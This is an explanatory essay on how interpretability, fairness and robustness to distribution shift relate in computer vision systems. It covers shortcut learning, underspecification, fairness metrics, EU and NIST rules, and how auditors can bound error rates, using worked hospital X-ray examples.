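# Trusting vision systems in the open world: interpretability, fairness and robustness to distribution shift

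## The three properties, the open world and the black box

A computer vision system takes in images or video and returns information that people or machines can act on, such as the name of a disease, a box around a pedestrian or the identity of a face. Nearly all current systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets using example images. Hospitals use them to read scans, carmakers to find the road, and police forces to look for wanted people in a crowd. A system that passed its developers' tests before release can still do much worse when the cameras, places, people or objects differ from those in its training images.

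Discussions of when to trust a vision system often focus on three properties. Robustness is the ability to stay accurate when the data change. Fairness concerns whether errors fall more heavily on some groups of people than on others, and interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what an output depends on. All three are harder to secure in the open world, where conditions, populations and kinds of object can appear that nobody listed beforehand. They are also harder to check when the system is a black box.

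### How a vision model learns, and what its test measures

To a computer, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of about 150,000 numbers. A model that sorts such photographs multiplies and adds these numbers, layer after layer, and ends with one score per label: 0.92 for "malignant", say, and 0.08 for "benign". Before training the weights are random, and the scores are worthless. The developer feeds in images that people have already labelled, computes a loss (a number that grows as the scores stray from the right label) and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, a survey of the field, write the quantity that training drives down as an average over the n training images:

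L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here h is the model, xᵢ an image, yᵢ its label and ℓ the loss on that one image.

A large network can memorise its training images, so a low average error on them doesn't show that it will work on new ones. Developers therefore keep a random part of the collection, often a tenth or a fifth, out of training and measure the error on that part. With 10,000 held-out images, a standard statistical bound called Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured error within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error in at least 95 of every 100 such tests.

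But "true error" in that sentence means the error on further images from the same source. The bound assumes that the test images are independent draws from the distribution on which the model will be used. Ten million test scans from one hospital would give the error there to within 0.05 percentage points, but would leave the error at another hospital across town about as uncertain as before. Adhikarla and colleagues consider the same-source assumption risky because it rarely holds in real use. They ask whether a model with 99% accuracy on its test set has learned the parts of the problem that the dataset's makers never considered, such as unusual lighting. Test accuracy can't show this, because the held-out images also lack whatever the makers left out of the dataset.

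Researchers call data from the training source in-distribution, data from a different source out-of-distribution, and the difference between the two distribution shift.

### Five ways the data can change

Writing the source as a joint probability P(x, y) of images x and labels y helps because its parts can change separately.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a hospital's new X-ray machine may produce images with higher contrast, but a radiologist would still give each patient the same diagnosis.

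The class frequencies P(y) can also change while the images within each class look the same. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier catches 90% of malignant lesions and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones. In a specialist clinic where one lesion in five is malignant, about 69% of its alarms are correct. In a general practice where one in 200 is malignant, about 4% are. These numbers are invented, but whenever malignant lesions become rarer and the two error rates stay the same, a smaller share of alarms is correct.

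A change in the mix of groups works in a similar way. A face matcher might be right for 98% of people in one group and 88% in another. Its overall accuracy would be 97% if the first group made up 90% of the population, but 93% if the groups were equal in size, with no change in the model or within either group.

The relation between image and label can change as well. A health service lowers its threshold for referring patients to an eye clinic, and a retinal photograph that used to carry the label "no referral" now carries "refer". Adhikarla and colleagues describe a subtler version by splitting the image into the label and a nuisance attribute, such as the background:

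P(label) = Σ P(label | attribute) × P(attribute)

If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, grass predicts the label "cow" in those photographs. It doesn't help identify a cow on a beach, although the cow looks the same. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, such as the grass, is called a shortcut.

Finally, entirely new classes can appear. A street-scene model whose label list predates the spread of electric scooters has no label for them. An ordinary classifier divides all its confidence among the labels it has, so it labels a scooter as a bicycle or a pedestrian, possibly with a high score.

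In practice, these shifts occur together. A second hospital usually has different scanners, a different rate of disease and different patients, so it is unclear from a drop in accuracy alone which change was responsible. Adhikarla and colleagues also count deliberate attacks as a kind of shift, but resistance to attack is better treated separately, because an attacker searches for an input that fools the model, while a new camera or a snowfall involves no such search.

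### Measuring robustness, fairness and interpretability

A robustness claim needs to report accuracy on both in-distribution test data and the new source, because the difference between them doesn't show how accurate the model is. Adhikarla and colleagues define robustness as consistency between the two accuracies, and accept that a model that does badly on both still counts as robust. By their definition, a model with 70% accuracy on both is more robust than one that falls from 99% to 90%, even though the second model is more accurate on both.

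Fairness has many definitions, and those that matter most for vision systems compare error rates between groups. For a yes-or-no decision there are two. The true positive rate of a group is the share of its real cases that the system catches; the false positive rate is the share of its non-cases that the system wrongly flags. A fairness gap is the difference in one of these rates between two groups:

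TPR gap = P(flag | case, group A) − P(flag | case, group B)

FPR gap = P(flag | non-case, group A) − P(flag | non-case, group B)

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines equal opportunity as the first gap being zero, and equalised odds as both gaps being zero. The choice between them matters in face search, where a system compares passers-by with a watchlist. The two rates there are the true positive identification rate (TPIR), the share of listed people whom the system correctly flags, and the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of unlisted people whom it wrongly flags. A system with a TPIR of 90% in both groups meets equal opportunity. It fails equalised odds if its FPIR is one in 1,000 for one group and one in 100 for the other, which exposes unlisted people in the second group to ten times the risk of a police stop. As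 with robustness, a gap alone can mislead, because a system that never flags anyone has no gap in either rate.

Interpretability is the least settled of the three, partly because it has no agreed unit of measurement. One approach is to build a model that people can follow from the start, such as a short list of rules, a decision tree, or a network that compares each image with a few stored prototypes. The other is to leave the model as it is and add an explanation method, which shows after the fact what an output depended on. Kshirsagar's overview, *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems*, describes the best-known methods. LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one's behaviour around a single input. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the input features. Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the image regions that counted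 most for a label.

Kshirsagar also distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones, which people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what an expert would expect, and faithful if it reflects what the model computed. A heat map centred on the tumour may look right to a radiologist even though the score came from a mark at the edge of the film. Models built to be understood avoid this mismatch, but in her account they can represent a narrower range of patterns.

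### Opaque models and closed systems

People use "black box" for two obstacles. A model is opaque when its workings are hard to understand even for someone who has all its weights. A system is closed when outsiders can submit images and see results but cannot look inside. A large network is still opaque after its developer publishes the weights. A ten-line scoring rule that a company keeps secret is closed, though anyone who saw it could understand it within minutes. Commercial face recognition services are commonly both opaque and closed. Research on explanation addresses opacity, but outsiders can gain access to a closed system only through a contract, a law or a leak.

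Closure also comes in degrees.

| Level of access | What the outsider receives | What the outsider can then find out |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | The final answer for each submitted image | Error rates by group and by source, at the vendor's chosen threshold |
| Scores | A number for each possible answer | Error rates at other thresholds; whether confidence falls on unfamiliar images |
| Internals | Weights, activations (the values that pass between layers) and gradients (how a small change to an input or weight would alter the output) | Grad-CAM and similar explanations; which internal features drive an output |
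| Training data and documentation | The images, their origin, and records of earlier tests | Which groups and conditions the data left out; whether a new test set is out-of-distribution at all |

The first two rows together make up query access, and the third is internal access. The third and fourth can each be granted without the other, since a vendor can hand over documents without weights, and many developers publish weights without the training data. The fourth matters because distribution shift is a difference from the training data, so an outsider who doesn't know what those data were cannot tell whether a good result on a new test set shows robustness or only that the model had seen similar images before. How much of this access an auditor needs is in dispute.

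### How the three came to stand on one list

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. The guidelines set out seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental wellbeing; and accountability. Transparency includes explainability, and robustness covers attacks, fallback plans, accuracy and reproducibility. The group derived the requirements from four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), which it based on fundamental rights. It describes the requirements as equally important and mutually supporting but doesn't explain how fairness, for instance, would support robustness.

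The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed in January 2023 with its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for organisations. It also lists seven characteristics: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Robustness, defined as the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances, falls under the first. Unlike the European list, the framework treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, and accountability and transparency as related to all of them. NIST also warns that addressing the characteristics one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, since they often trade off against each other. These trade-offs are a reason to consider the characteristics together, but they are evidence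 of conflict at least as much as of mutual support.

The EU AI Act of 2024 turned similar requirements into law for "high-risk" systems. Article 10 requires training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, and it requires providers to look for and correct biases. Providers must also account for the geographical and practical setting of use. This is about as close as the Act comes to naming distribution shift. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation deploying a system to interpret its output, along with instructions that state its accuracy and robustness and, where appropriate, its performance on particular groups. Article 15 requires the system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout its life. None of the three articles sets a numerical threshold.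 The Act groups these requirements because each reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 13 makes one practical connection between them by requiring providers to disclose the results of the tests under Article 15.

These duties do not bind anyone yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics under the first date. The National Law Review puts law enforcement under the first date too, and medical devices under the product rules. A new police face search system therefore falls under the first date, originally 2 August 2026, and a diagnostic model built into a scanner falls under the second. High-risk systems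 already in use by public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, and AI components of the EU's large shared databases have until 31 December 2030, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

The amending law behind the new dates, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing the technical standards that are supposed to give providers concrete ways to comply. For now, there is no official answer to how robust a system must be. The law also affects how fairness can be measured. Computing a gap between ethnic groups requires records of who belongs to which group, and European data protection law restricts such records. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process them to detect and correct bias, exceptionally and under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this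 permission to organisations that deploy those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. Its recital on the subject does not mention outside auditors.

### Research that joins them for the open world

Technical papers often use the same terms with different meanings. *Bridging Trustworthiness and Open-World Learning* (Du, Tan and colleagues, 2023) combines interpretability, generalization and robustness but leaves out fairness. In that paper, "generalization" includes coping with shifted data, and "robustness" means recognising inputs from unknown classes.

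The two-stage method begins with an optimisation problem whose terms have a known meaning, such as reconstructing the data from as few building blocks as possible. Such problems are usually solved by repeating one update step many times. The method turns each repetition into a network layer and lets training set its parameters, so that every layer has a stated job. The paper calls this design-level interpretability. To help with unknown classes, an extra loss term pushes the network towards more evenly spread scores on unlabelled samples, leaving out the top and bottom tenth in a ranking of the network's outputs. Afterwards, any input whose highest score is at or below a threshold is labelled "unknown". The threshold is set on validation data, halfway between the average top score of all samples and the average top score of the most uncertain tenth.

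In their experiments, Du and colleagues withheld between one and three classes and labelled 10% of the remaining data. On Scene15, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes, with one class withheld, their best variant reached 60.7% accuracy against 58.9% for the best rival. On MITIndoor with three withheld, a rival reached 44.0% against their 42.1%. Their method improved accuracy on most datasets, but often only slightly. The withheld classes came from the same collections as the rest, so the experiments tested new classes but not new cameras, places or populations. The evidence for interpretability is weaker still, consisting of accuracy comparisons and plots in which known and unknown samples separate more cleanly. They did not check whether people understand the network any better. To explain why these properties belong together, they cite three complaints that users have about AI and address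 each with a separate component.

Truong (2024), in *Towards Robust and Fair Vision Learning in Open-World Environments*, a doctoral dissertation, does include fairness, but between classes of object. His task is segmentation, in which a model assigns a label to every pixel of a street scene. A fair model in his sense has the same expected loss for every class, and his objective adds up the differences over all pairs of classes:

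Σ | E[loss on class i] − E[loss on class j] |

He proves that this sum cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the ordinary training loss, so a model with no loss would have no gap. When some loss remains, however, classes that fill many pixels, such as road, dominate the weight updates, and small ones, such as traffic lights and people, have little influence. To correct this, he reweights training as if every class were equally common and penalises implausible scene layouts.

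Unlike the official lists, Truong draws a specific link between two of the properties. He states that unfairness between classes may grow when a model moves to a new domain, and that the usual adaptation methods raise average accuracy without guaranteeing fairness. Figures elsewhere in his dissertation support this. A model trained on computer-generated streets and tested on real ones scored 64.9 for road and 0.1 for traffic lights, on a scale where 100 means that the predicted and true regions coincide. After adaptation with one of Truong's own methods, which has no fairness term, road rose to 92.8 and traffic lights to 17.6. The average over 16 classes rose from 33.7 to 46.2, but the gap between those two classes widened from about 65 points to 75. These figures don't show whether the same happens between groups of people. The dissertation lists interpretability among the field's open challenges,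 but no chapter is mainly about it.

Broader surveys also disagree on how to group these properties. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) puts robustness to distribution shift under "reliability", and fairness and transparency under "responsibility". Its closing chapter, on intersections between topics, pairs fairness with security and with the detection of AI-generated content, but none of the chapter's headings pairs fairness with distribution shift, or explainability with anything. Kshirsagar comes closest to describing a mechanism. She calls explainability, robust detection, the detection of anomalies and bias, and human oversight "mutually reinforcing", arguing that explanations help people supervise a system and that their corrections then make it more robust over time. The claim is testable, but it depends on explanations being faithful and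 on supervisors noticing what they reveal, and she measures neither.

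## Why the three properties depend on one another in theory

Kshirsagar's case for treating the properties together depends on people reading explanations and correcting the model. Another argument concerns the model itself. If it has learned to rely on one wrong feature, that fault can make it less accurate in other settings and less accurate for one group than another, and can mean that its outputs are based on something no doctor would accept as a reason. A hypothetical hospital example illustrates this.

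### One scanner mark, three problems

A hospital trains a model to detect a lung disease on X-ray films. Group A makes up 90% of its patients and group B the other 10%. Two features of a film help predict the diagnosis. One is a faint shadow caused by the disease, which agrees with the diagnosis for 85% of patients in each group. The other is a mark that one scanner leaves at the edge of the film. Staff send nearly all the ill patients in group A to that scanner, so the mark agrees with the diagnosis for 95% of group A but only 60% of group B.

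A model that follows the mark is right for 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5% of patients, compared with 85% for a model that follows the sign. Training reduces the average loss, so it favours the mark. Suppose that the model can use both features, that half the patients are ill, that each feature is equally reliable for ill and healthy patients, and that the two features err independently. When the features disagree, the mark is right about 66% of the time, so the best yes-or-no answer always follows the mark.

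| Where the model works | Mark: group A | Mark: group B | Mark: overall | Sign: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital, 90% group A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 85% |
| Same scanners, half group A and half group B | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 85% |
| A hospital where the mark appears at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 85% |

Changing to a half-and-half mix of patients lowers the model's overall accuracy by 14 points. The sign becomes the better predictor once group A falls below about 71% of patients. When the mark appears at random, the fairness gap falls from 35 points to zero, but only because the model is now guessing for everyone. An inspector who tracked only the gap would mistake this for an improvement.

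Before the model left the training hospital, a correct explanation would have shown that its output depended on the mark and not on the shadow. A radiologist would know that the mark is not part of the disease and could ask the next hospital whether its scanners leave one. By counting how often the mark agreed with the diagnosis in each group, she could have calculated every figure in the table beforehand. Accuracy figures for each group would have been enough to reveal the 35-point gap, but not the risk of using the model at a hospital where the mark is unrelated to the diagnosis. All this assumes that the explanation is correct, and experiments are needed to test whether existing methods produce correct explanations.

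The developer can crop the mark out of every film and retrain the model. The new model relies on the sign, which is a reason doctors accept, and is right for 85% of patients in each group at all three hospitals. This one change improves all three properties, although at the training hospital accuracy rises by 25 points for group B and falls by 10 points for group A.

The accuracy gap between groups can even reverse. Suppose the model can infer a patient's group from the film, and learns to follow the mark for group A and the sign for group B. At the training hospital, its overall accuracy is 94%, and it is 10 points more accurate for group A than for group B. Where the mark appears at random, it is right for 50% of group A and 85% of group B.

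### Shortcut learning as a common cause

The mark is a shortcut, and real models have learned similar ones. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

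"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" shows how a held-out test can miss a shortcut. It describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons, with stars always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, so it did well on held-out images with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when the shapes moved.

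Geirhos and colleagues argue that many failures of neural networks, which researchers had studied separately, are symptoms of this one problem. Their examples include failing to recognize cows on beaches and high error rates on the faces of minority groups. The face example fits their argument less clearly than the cow example, because a network that has seen few faces from a group may have learned too little about them, without relying on any wrong feature.

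A network can learn a shortcut because it is simple as well as because it is accurate. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small network trained on a task where the true label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone, while a simpler feature correlates with the label directly. The simpler feature eventually suppresses the true pattern during training, and the paper proves that this always happens when the correlation is as strong as possible. Measurements in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) also showed that shortcuts are easier to learn when they correlate more strongly with the label. Both results come from simplified settings, but they suggest that accuracy alone doesn't determine which features a network learns.

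People may be unable to see the shortcut. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied traces that cameras and image compression leave in the pixels. In a large web collection, for example, photographs captioned as football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so a trace of the lens helps to predict the subject. To test whether models exploit such links, they recompressed the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes of object. They assigned each class one of 22 compression settings and varied the share of its images that received it. As the link between class and compression grew stronger, the trained models did better on test images compressed in the same way and worse on the original ones, much as the hospital model does well only where the mark works. These models also became better at identifying the camera's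 maker, although the researchers had not strengthened any link between class and maker.

A heat map would help little here, since it points to a region and a compression trace covers the whole image. Looking inside the network may not isolate the fault either. Konstantinov (2025) found that shortcut learning is spread through the whole network, with early layers contributing mostly by encoding the misleading feature and later layers mostly by losing the genuine feature (*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*).

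A feature is therefore a shortcut only relative to another feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines shortcuts this way, comparing two features by the model's performance on samples where they conflict. In the hospital example, those samples are films with the mark but no shadow, or the shadow but no mark. Anyone who can submit such films can find out which feature the model follows without access to its internals, but only if they already suspect the mark.

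### Underspecification: when the test cannot choose

In the hospital example, the mark predicts the diagnosis more accurately than the sign on the training data, so every training run would produce a model that follows the mark. Now suppose that the mark agrees with the diagnosis for 88% of group A and 58% of group B, and that its overall accuracy at the training hospital is therefore 85%, the same as the sign's. The held-out test can't distinguish a model that follows the mark from one that follows the sign, and which one the hospital gets may depend on the random starting weights. If patients were split evenly between the two groups, the model that follows the mark would score 73% and the one that follows the sign would score 85%.

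D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from structural failure, where relying on the wrong feature improves accuracy on the training data, as in the original hospital example. Avoiding a structural failure lowers accuracy at the training hospital, whereas under underspecification a better model with the same test accuracy already exists, and the hospital only needs a further test to identify it. Such tests, which D'Amour and colleagues call stress tests, deliberately change the conditions, split the results by group or alter single images to see how the output changes.

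They trained each model many times, changing only random choices such as the starting weights. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on the JFT-300M collection. They stress-tested the copies on ImageNet-C, which contains artificially damaged versions of the test images, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

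| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation, points) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation, points) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Severe change of contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Heavy motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Severe change of brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
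| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

These accuracies come from networks of 2020 and earlier, so their variation between copies of the same network matters more than their level. Copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy on the held-out images, but their accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. Held-out accuracy didn't reliably predict which copies would do well on the pixelated images. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet images on average, and on 51% of ObjectNet images. The larger network was more accurate throughout, but its copies also differed more on the stress tests than on the ordinary test.

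The same group tested two medical models. Ten copies of a network for diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable confidence scores on the familiar cameras, but the reliability of their scores clearly differed on the new type. For ten copies of a skin-disease classifier, accuracy within some skin types varied more than overall accuracy, so some copies would look less fair than others trained the same way. This fairness result is tentative because chance could explain most of the variation, and only one skin type, with 798 test images, showed signs of a systematic difference (p = 0.03).

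Later work has applied the idea to how researchers compare and choose models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that in 86% of medical-imaging classification papers, the claim to beat a rival method had more than a 5% chance of being false. It adds the variation between random seeds, so such claims need more evidence. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a prostate cancer case study, uses clinicians' experience to constrain models that the data leave underspecified. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest stress test that can decide between two candidate models. In the tied version of the hospital example, one film with the mark and no shadow would be enough to decide.

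Underspecification makes interpretability useful in practice, because a correct explanation could distinguish the two hospital models when test accuracy can't. It also means that an explanation of last year's model may not hold for a retrained copy with the same score.

### A proof that links fairness to robustness

The hospital example connects fairness to robustness through arithmetic, and Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, turn the connection into a theorem. They consider tasks in which the diagnosis and the patient's group both influence the image. Write R(A, y) for the average loss on patients in group A with diagnosis y, and R(B, y) for the same in group B. The overall loss is then

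R = Σ P(y) × [P(A | y) × R(A, y) + P(B | y) × R(B, y)]

where the sum runs over ill and healthy patients. Their fairness condition, separation, is a stricter version of equalised odds. Among ill patients the model's scores must have the same distribution in both groups, and likewise among healthy patients. Separation makes R(A, y) equal to R(B, y). The shares of the two groups then multiply equal numbers, so changing the shares leaves the overall loss where it was. A model that is fair in this sense keeps its average performance when the link between group and disease changes, provided that the overall rate of disease and the appearance of each kind of patient stay the same.

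They also prove a partial converse. Among models whose loss stays stable under such changes, the best one satisfies separation, provided that the disease affects the image through features that the group doesn't alter. They consider this assumption plausible for pneumonia and sex, but not for heart disease and age, because the same heart condition produces different electrical traces in children and adults.

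Another fairness criterion, demographic parity, conflicts with robustness here. It requires the model to give both groups the same average score regardless of diagnosis. If the disease is more common in one group, the best stable model gives that group higher scores on average, so enforcing parity makes the model worse.

To test the theory, Makar and D'Amour selected chest X-rays so that 90% of the pneumonia patients in training were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. An ordinary network learned to use sex as a shortcut. It did best on data with the same imbalance, and its performance fell quickly as the imbalance weakened or reversed. A method designed to keep the loss stable came closer to equalised odds than a method that enforced separation directly. Makar and D'Amour attribute this partly to sample size, because the direct method must split each small batch of training images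 by diagnosis before comparing the groups.

The theorem covers only some of the changes that a robust model must withstand. If the scanner mark agreed with the diagnosis for 90% of each group, the model that relies on the mark would satisfy equalised odds, and no change in the mix of patients would affect its accuracy. But its accuracy would fall to 50% at a hospital where the mark appeared at random.

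### The invariance account

*Position* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes that all three properties share a common form, called invariance, in which the model's behaviour must stay the same under certain changes.

Robustness requires the loss to stay within bounds across a family of environments, such as hospitals with different scanners. Fairness requires the model's behaviour to stay the same when a protected attribute such as age or sex changes, either overall or among people with the same true label. Explainability requires the output to stay the same under irrelevant changes and respond predictably to relevant ones. Privacy can be defined similarly, as stability when one person's data enter or leave the training set. In the hospital example, the model that relies on the shadow is robust, fair and explainable, because its accuracy doesn't depend on the mark or the patient's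 group and its output changes only when the shadow does.

The demands conflict when they concern different changes. Training for accuracy encourages a model to use every correlation in the training data, including those that another demand rules out. For example, a fairness rule may require equal predictions across age groups even though age has a real biological effect on the illness, so a model can satisfy the rule only by discarding useful medical information. Binkyte and colleagues argue that a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it influences, can soften such conflicts. The graph shows which routes from age to the outcome are legitimate, so a developer can block only the illegitimate ones.

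They illustrate this with 6,000 simulated patients and a model that predicts who will return to hospital within 30 days. Age affects readmission through a laboratory value, which counts as a legitimate pathway, and through insurance type, which doesn't. Each hospital also leaves an artefact in its images that has no effect on readmission. They compared five methods and tested robustness on a hospital left out of training.

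Making predictions equal across age groups reduced the model's reliance on insurance, but also on the laboratory value, because both are related to age and the penalty didn't distinguish between them. The model then relied more on the artefact, a shortcut that carried no fairness penalty because it is unrelated to age. The method with access to the true causal graph scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A method with only partial causal knowledge, which also trained on four extra simulated hospitals, scored best on robustness.

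The simulation shows that the conflict can occur, but it is weak evidence that the causal method resolves it. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one simulated world with one set of coefficients and gave their causal method the true graph. That method was also the only one to receive the hospital's identity directly. Its explainability score was guaranteed to be perfect, because they measured explainability as the share of variation in the predictions that came from approved features, and the method used only those.

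This measure also differs from interpretability in the usual sense. The score reflects whether a model relies on the right features, while an explanation is supposed to help people find out which features it relies on. A one-line rule, "report disease if the mark is present", is as easy to understand as any model could be, yet it would score zero. A vast network that relied only on approved features would score perfectly even if nobody could follow its workings.

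### Where would an image's causal graph come from?

In the simulation, every variable has its own column and the image artefact is a single number, but a real film is just a grid of brightness values. Somebody has to name the mark and the shadow as features, locate them on each film, draw the arrows and decide which routes are acceptable. Those steps are most of the work, and a developer who knows about the mark can crop it out without drawing a graph.

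Even the direction of causation is hard to determine. Binkyte and colleagues write that features which cause the outcome stay predictive when conditions change, while non-causal shortcuts don't. In diagnosis, however, the disease causes the shadow, so a rule that kept only causes of the disease would discard the shadow along with the mark. The direction may reverse if the label records what a radiologist wrote after looking at the film, because the shadow then influenced the label. Two datasets of identical films could therefore need different causal graphs because their labels were made differently.

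Experts could draw the graph, but their judgements may be subjective and the approach doesn't scale well to complicated problems. Algorithms can try to infer the graph from data, but Binkyte and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Locatello and others that the separate factors behind an image can't be identified from observational data without further assumptions. Training on data from several hospitals avoids the need for a full graph, because a feature that works in only some of them is visibly unreliable. But if all the training hospitals use the same scanner in the same way, the mark looks as stable as the shadow, a limitation Binkyte and colleagues also acknowledge.

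The traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied are a hard case, since few experts would think to include compression settings in a causal graph of an X-ray. But the remedies they tested give some support to the hope that partial knowledge is enough. Training on blurred, recoloured and grey versions of the images made models less sensitive to many kinds of trace. A correction that targeted compression in already trained models also reduced sensitivity to traces it hadn't targeted. It required only a suspicion that low-level traces mattered, not a causal graph. Such a correction may not help against other kinds of shortcut, such as a visible mark, and Stojnić and colleagues note earlier work in which reducing one bias strengthened others.

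The causal argument is therefore most convincing where people already know the main variables. Makar and D'Amour's method needs only each training patient's diagnosis and group, and nobody has to specify the useful image features. But in the open world, the most damaging shortcut may be one that nobody has listed.

### The case for three separate problems

Critics of the common-cause view can use simple counterexamples to show that no two of the three properties guarantee the third. If the mark agrees with the diagnosis for 90% of patients in both groups, a model that follows it is fair but not robust. If a genuine sign of disease is harder to see in group B, it might agree with the diagnosis for 90% of group A but only 70% of group B in every hospital. A model that follows this sign relies only on sound medical evidence, and each group's error rates can stay the same across hospitals, but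 the model is still unfair. It has no shortcut to remove, so group B needs a better scan or a second test. A one-line rule based on a mark can also be perfectly interpretable but neither fair nor robust.

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) finds that developers can guarantee fairness and robustness independently in tasks where the input causes the label and only the distribution of inputs changes. When several shifts occur together, as they usually do between hospitals, its analysis leaves only predictors that are insufficient or trivial.

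There is also evidence of trade-offs in trained models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured nine qualities of 326 image classifiers, including class balance, which is how evenly accuracy and confidence are spread over the classes. Training on deliberately misleading images raised resistance to attack from 0.12 to 0.52, on a scale where 1 means no loss of accuracy, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 82% to 74% and class balance from 0.80 to 0.78. Networks with B-cos, a component designed to make models more interpretable, kept 26% of their accuracy on damaged images, while comparable standard networks kept 58%. On images from other domains, such as sketches, the figures were 46% and 56%.

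The same study contains some of the best evidence for a common cause. Across all 326 models, most qualities rose and fell together. Models that relied on the object rather than its background tended to do better on every other quality except calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, as we would expect if shortcuts caused many of the failures. Self-supervised training, in which a network first learns from images without labels, raised accuracy, class balance and robustness to new domains together when developers then fine-tuned the whole network. But these networks had usually seen more data, so general competence could explain the pattern just as well as the removal of shortcuts could. Class balance between types of object is also a poor substitute for fairness between people, and Hesse and colleagues didn't measure explainability.

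Grouping the properties can also hide the trade-offs. Hesse and colleagues combine their nine measures into one score. The top-ranked model keeps 86% of its accuracy on images from new domains and has a class balance of 0.83, while the runner-up keeps 74% and has a class balance of 0.93. Their overall scores are close, at 1.08 and 1.03, so a buyer who saw only those scores could not tell that choosing the top model meant giving up some class balance for robustness. Similarly, it is true that all three properties improved when the hospital cropped out the mark, but that summary leaves out the ten points that group A lost.

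The two views imply different results when a developer removes a suspected shortcut and changes nothing else. If the shortcut caused both problems, the fairness gap and the loss of accuracy at a new hospital should shrink together. If only the accuracy loss shrinks, as it would where a disease is harder to see in one group, the causes are separate and group B needs its own remedy. Researchers have tried a version of this comparison by removing demographic information from what a model learns.

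## What theory can guarantee from a model's outputs alone

To find out whether removing a shortcut has narrowed a fairness gap, an auditor has to measure the gap, often using only the model's answers to a set of images. Testing the model on more people reduces some of the uncertainty in this measurement. More images don't reduce the rest, which concerns correct labels she hasn't seen or a setting that differs from the one she tested.

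### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an auditor shows a face search system 300 people who are not on the watchlist, and it flags none of them. The true false positive identification rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, a paper on small medical trials, derives the general form for n tests without a failure, which at 95% confidence is

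upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 people, the exact limit is 0.99% and the approximation is 1%. A single false alarm would have raised the limit to about 1.6%. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the auditor needs to test about 3,000 people and find no false alarms.

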